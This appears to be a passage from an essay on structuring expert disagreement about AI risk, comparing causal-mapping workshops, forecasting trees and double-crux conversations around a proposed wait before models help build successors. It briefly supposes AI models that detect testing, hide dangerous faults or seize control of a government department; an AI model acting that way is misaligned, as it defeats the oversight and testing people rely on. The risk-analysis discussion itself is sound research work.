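| More testing → hidden faults found | Only if the model can't tell it is being tested | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Wait → developers outside the law catch up | Accepts | Accepts | Never considered | Accepts |
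| Wait → institutions go on depending on people | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Everyone rejects the last link, so the person who fears a gradual loss may see the proposed wait as harmless but irrelevant to that fear. In the small merged map, the sceptic valued early release because engineers learn from it. The wait limits a model's use in building its successor but need not delay its public release, so a sceptic could support it without giving up that belief.

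**Strengths on contested links.** In a one-day workshop, participants discuss only the links they dispute, then privately put numbers on them. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a stepwise method that uses cyberattacks as its main example, also asks experts about separate factors. When a critic doubted that this works better than asking directly about the overall risk, Krys, one of the modellers, replied that experts in their workshops preferred narrower questions. That preference doesn't prove that the answers are more accurate, so participants should also estimate the overall effect of the wait, which can then be checked against their answers about individual links.

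A participant who can't choose a single probability could instead give a range or say which of two links is stronger. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that when evidence is scarce, analysts have ways to express uncertainty other than a single probability.

For the contested link about testing, the facilitator might ask, "If ten models each had a dangerous hidden fault, how many of the faults would 90 days of testing reveal?" Suppose the person who fears a takeover says two and the sceptic says eight. The wait then seems more useful to the sceptic, but its value also depends on how likely such a fault is to cause a catastrophe if nobody finds it:

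benefit of the wait = risk without it × share of faults found and fixed.

If the first person puts the risk without the wait at 10%, the wait removes 2 percentage points. If the sceptic puts it at 0.1%, the wait removes only 0.08 points. The person with less faith in testing therefore has far more reason to want the wait. Even if the sceptic's faith in testing fell to two in ten, the wait would still remove little risk by the sceptic's estimate. The more likely crux is the risk without the wait, and the workshop should move on to the links behind that risk.

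The officials would receive a list of the contested links, showing who believes each one, what evidence might settle it and whether anyone's view of the wait depends on it. Each participant would also say what they would conclude if they were wrong about a link.

Participants would need roughly ten hours each, or 120 hours in total. If each team needs eight hours to draw each map and 40 to merge them, mapping would take the two teams 272 hours. Interviews, the workshop and the report might bring the staff total to about 350 hours. That staff total falls within the range that *Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates for formalising a single argument with MTAIR's approach.

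### What may not carry over from organisations

SODA developed in organisations where a client could end the discussion and act on the result. Nobody has that authority over AI. Even if a legislative committee sponsored the exercise, participants who disliked the map could take their case to a different committee, the press or another government. The exercise could still be useful to the committee, but its organisers shouldn't expect participants to feel bound by it. They should also avoid taking all their funding from an AI company or from a charity that campaigns against AI development, because half of the participants would distrust the map before seeing it.

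Participants in the AI dispute also have public reputations to protect. A manager who changes her mind in a company workshop might surprise a few colleagues, but a well-known sceptic who accepts, under some condition, that testing may miss dangerous faults could see that concession in a headline the next day without the condition. The people with the most at stake would then mark the map to match their public statements, and the exercise would only summarise what they had already published.

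Private marking reduces this pressure, but with three people in each group, readers could often guess who held an unusual view. The organisers could publish only each group's range of answers and let participants withdraw links before publication. Withdrawals would remove some of the most interesting concessions from the public version, but this is probably acceptable as long as the published map includes the number of links withdrawn.

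A deeper problem is the lack of outcomes to check judgments against. Shetland's network company could eventually see how its power supply performed, and managers who misjudge a market lose customers. If no AI catastrophe happens in the next five years, both a person who gave it a 10% chance and one who gave it 0.1% can say they expected this. Participants can check only the intermediate links against outcomes. For example, developers could plant known faults in a test model and count how many an outside team finds in 90 days. That would be direct evidence about the contested link on testing, though planted faults may be easier to find than ones a capable model hides.

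A map can also go out of date. An exercise on the scale proposed here would take several months from the first interview to the report, and a new AI model released in that time could make some of the interviews obsolete. Starting again each time would be impractical, but if the organisers record a date for every link and the evidence participants gave for it, they can go back through the 60 links and ask what has changed. This takes each participant about 20 minutes. The organisers would need to interview people again only if somebody raised a new concept.

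Disputed definitions may cause more trouble than disputed facts. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* gives the example of asking whether "mesa-optimizers" will emerge. The term refers to systems that develop an aim of their own in training, but researchers disagree about what counts. People who aren't already worried about mesa-optimizers may be unable to answer, so most answers would come from people who are.

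Some definitions also determine what counts as a cause. *Bucknall Case Study*, an appendix to Meyer's thesis, describes a paper in which AI helps a repressive regime monitor its citizens. The people extracting the argument couldn't tell whether monitoring causes a "stable repressive regime" or is part of what that phrase means. If it is part of the meaning, the map shouldn't have an arrow from monitoring to the regime, and experts' estimates of the arrow's strength would be meaningless.

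Amodei's proposal has the same weakness, because "much stronger" and "helps build" could mean many things. For example, it is unclear whether a model that only checks its successor's code for errors helps build it. Two participants who disagree about the wait may have different laws in mind. The organisers could give everyone the same three test cases before asking for any link strengths. Where people still disagree about whether the law should cover a case, the map should show the two versions as separate options.

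### Forecasting trees and paired conversations

Conditional forecasting trees deal better with the lack of outcomes. A forecaster estimates the probability of a distant event, such as human extinction from AI by 2100, and of a nearer event that might be informative about it. The forecaster then gives a probability for the distant event in case the nearer one happens, and another in case it doesn't. If p is the probability of the nearer event, and x and y are the two conditional probabilities, the average amount by which the forecaster expects to move is

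2p(1 − p) × the difference between x and y.

*Context and Theoretical Foundations* reports a 2024 study in which McCaslin and colleagues asked experts for simplified networks of informative questions. By the study's numerical measure of usefulness, these questions were nine times as useful as ordinary ones from forecasting platforms.

One of their trees puts the risk of extinction at 17%. It gives a 37% chance that AI will cause an early incident of "administrative disempowerment" by 2030. The risk would rise to 31.6% if this happened and fall to 14.3% if it didn't, so the expected change is about eight percentage points. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because the weighted average of the two branches is nearly 21%, not 17%. The discrepancy may come from combining different people's answers to each question, which can also distort a merged map.

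A tree contains forecasts that can be scored, which a cause map doesn't. But a tree records how much an event would change people's estimates, not why. Two forecasters might both raise their estimates after an AI system seized control of a government department, one because the system had pursued its own goal and the other because officials had handed it their work. Their trees could be identical even though they would want different laws in response.

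"Double crux" is a conversation technique from the Center for Applied Rationality, a California nonprofit. Two people who disagree each look for their cruxes and keep talking until they find one they share. The technique requires no software or merged vocabulary, and each person can correct a misunderstanding as soon as it arises. For two people who already trust each other, it is almost certainly a better choice than group causal mapping.

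Pairwise conversations take a lot of time with a group. If 12 people are split evenly among four positions, they form 54 pairs whose members hold different positions. If each of these pairs talked for two hours, the conversations would take 216 participant-hours, compared with 120 for the mapping exercise. Choosing one pair for each combination of positions cuts this to six conversations and 24 participant-hours, but then each result may depend on the two people chosen. A pair also tends to pursue the first crux it finds, so other routes to disaster may never come up.

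The three methods could be used in sequence. Organisers with little money could start with the six conversations, which would show whether opponents are willing to state their reasons and which terms cause difficulty. A mapping exercise is worth paying for only if the pairs name different cruxes and nobody can see how these fit together. The contested links on the map could then supply questions for a forecasting tree, such as whether an outside team will find a serious fault during a model's first 90 days that its developer missed. Participants would have to state their probabilities before the answer was known, so their forecasts on at least that part of the dispute could be scored.
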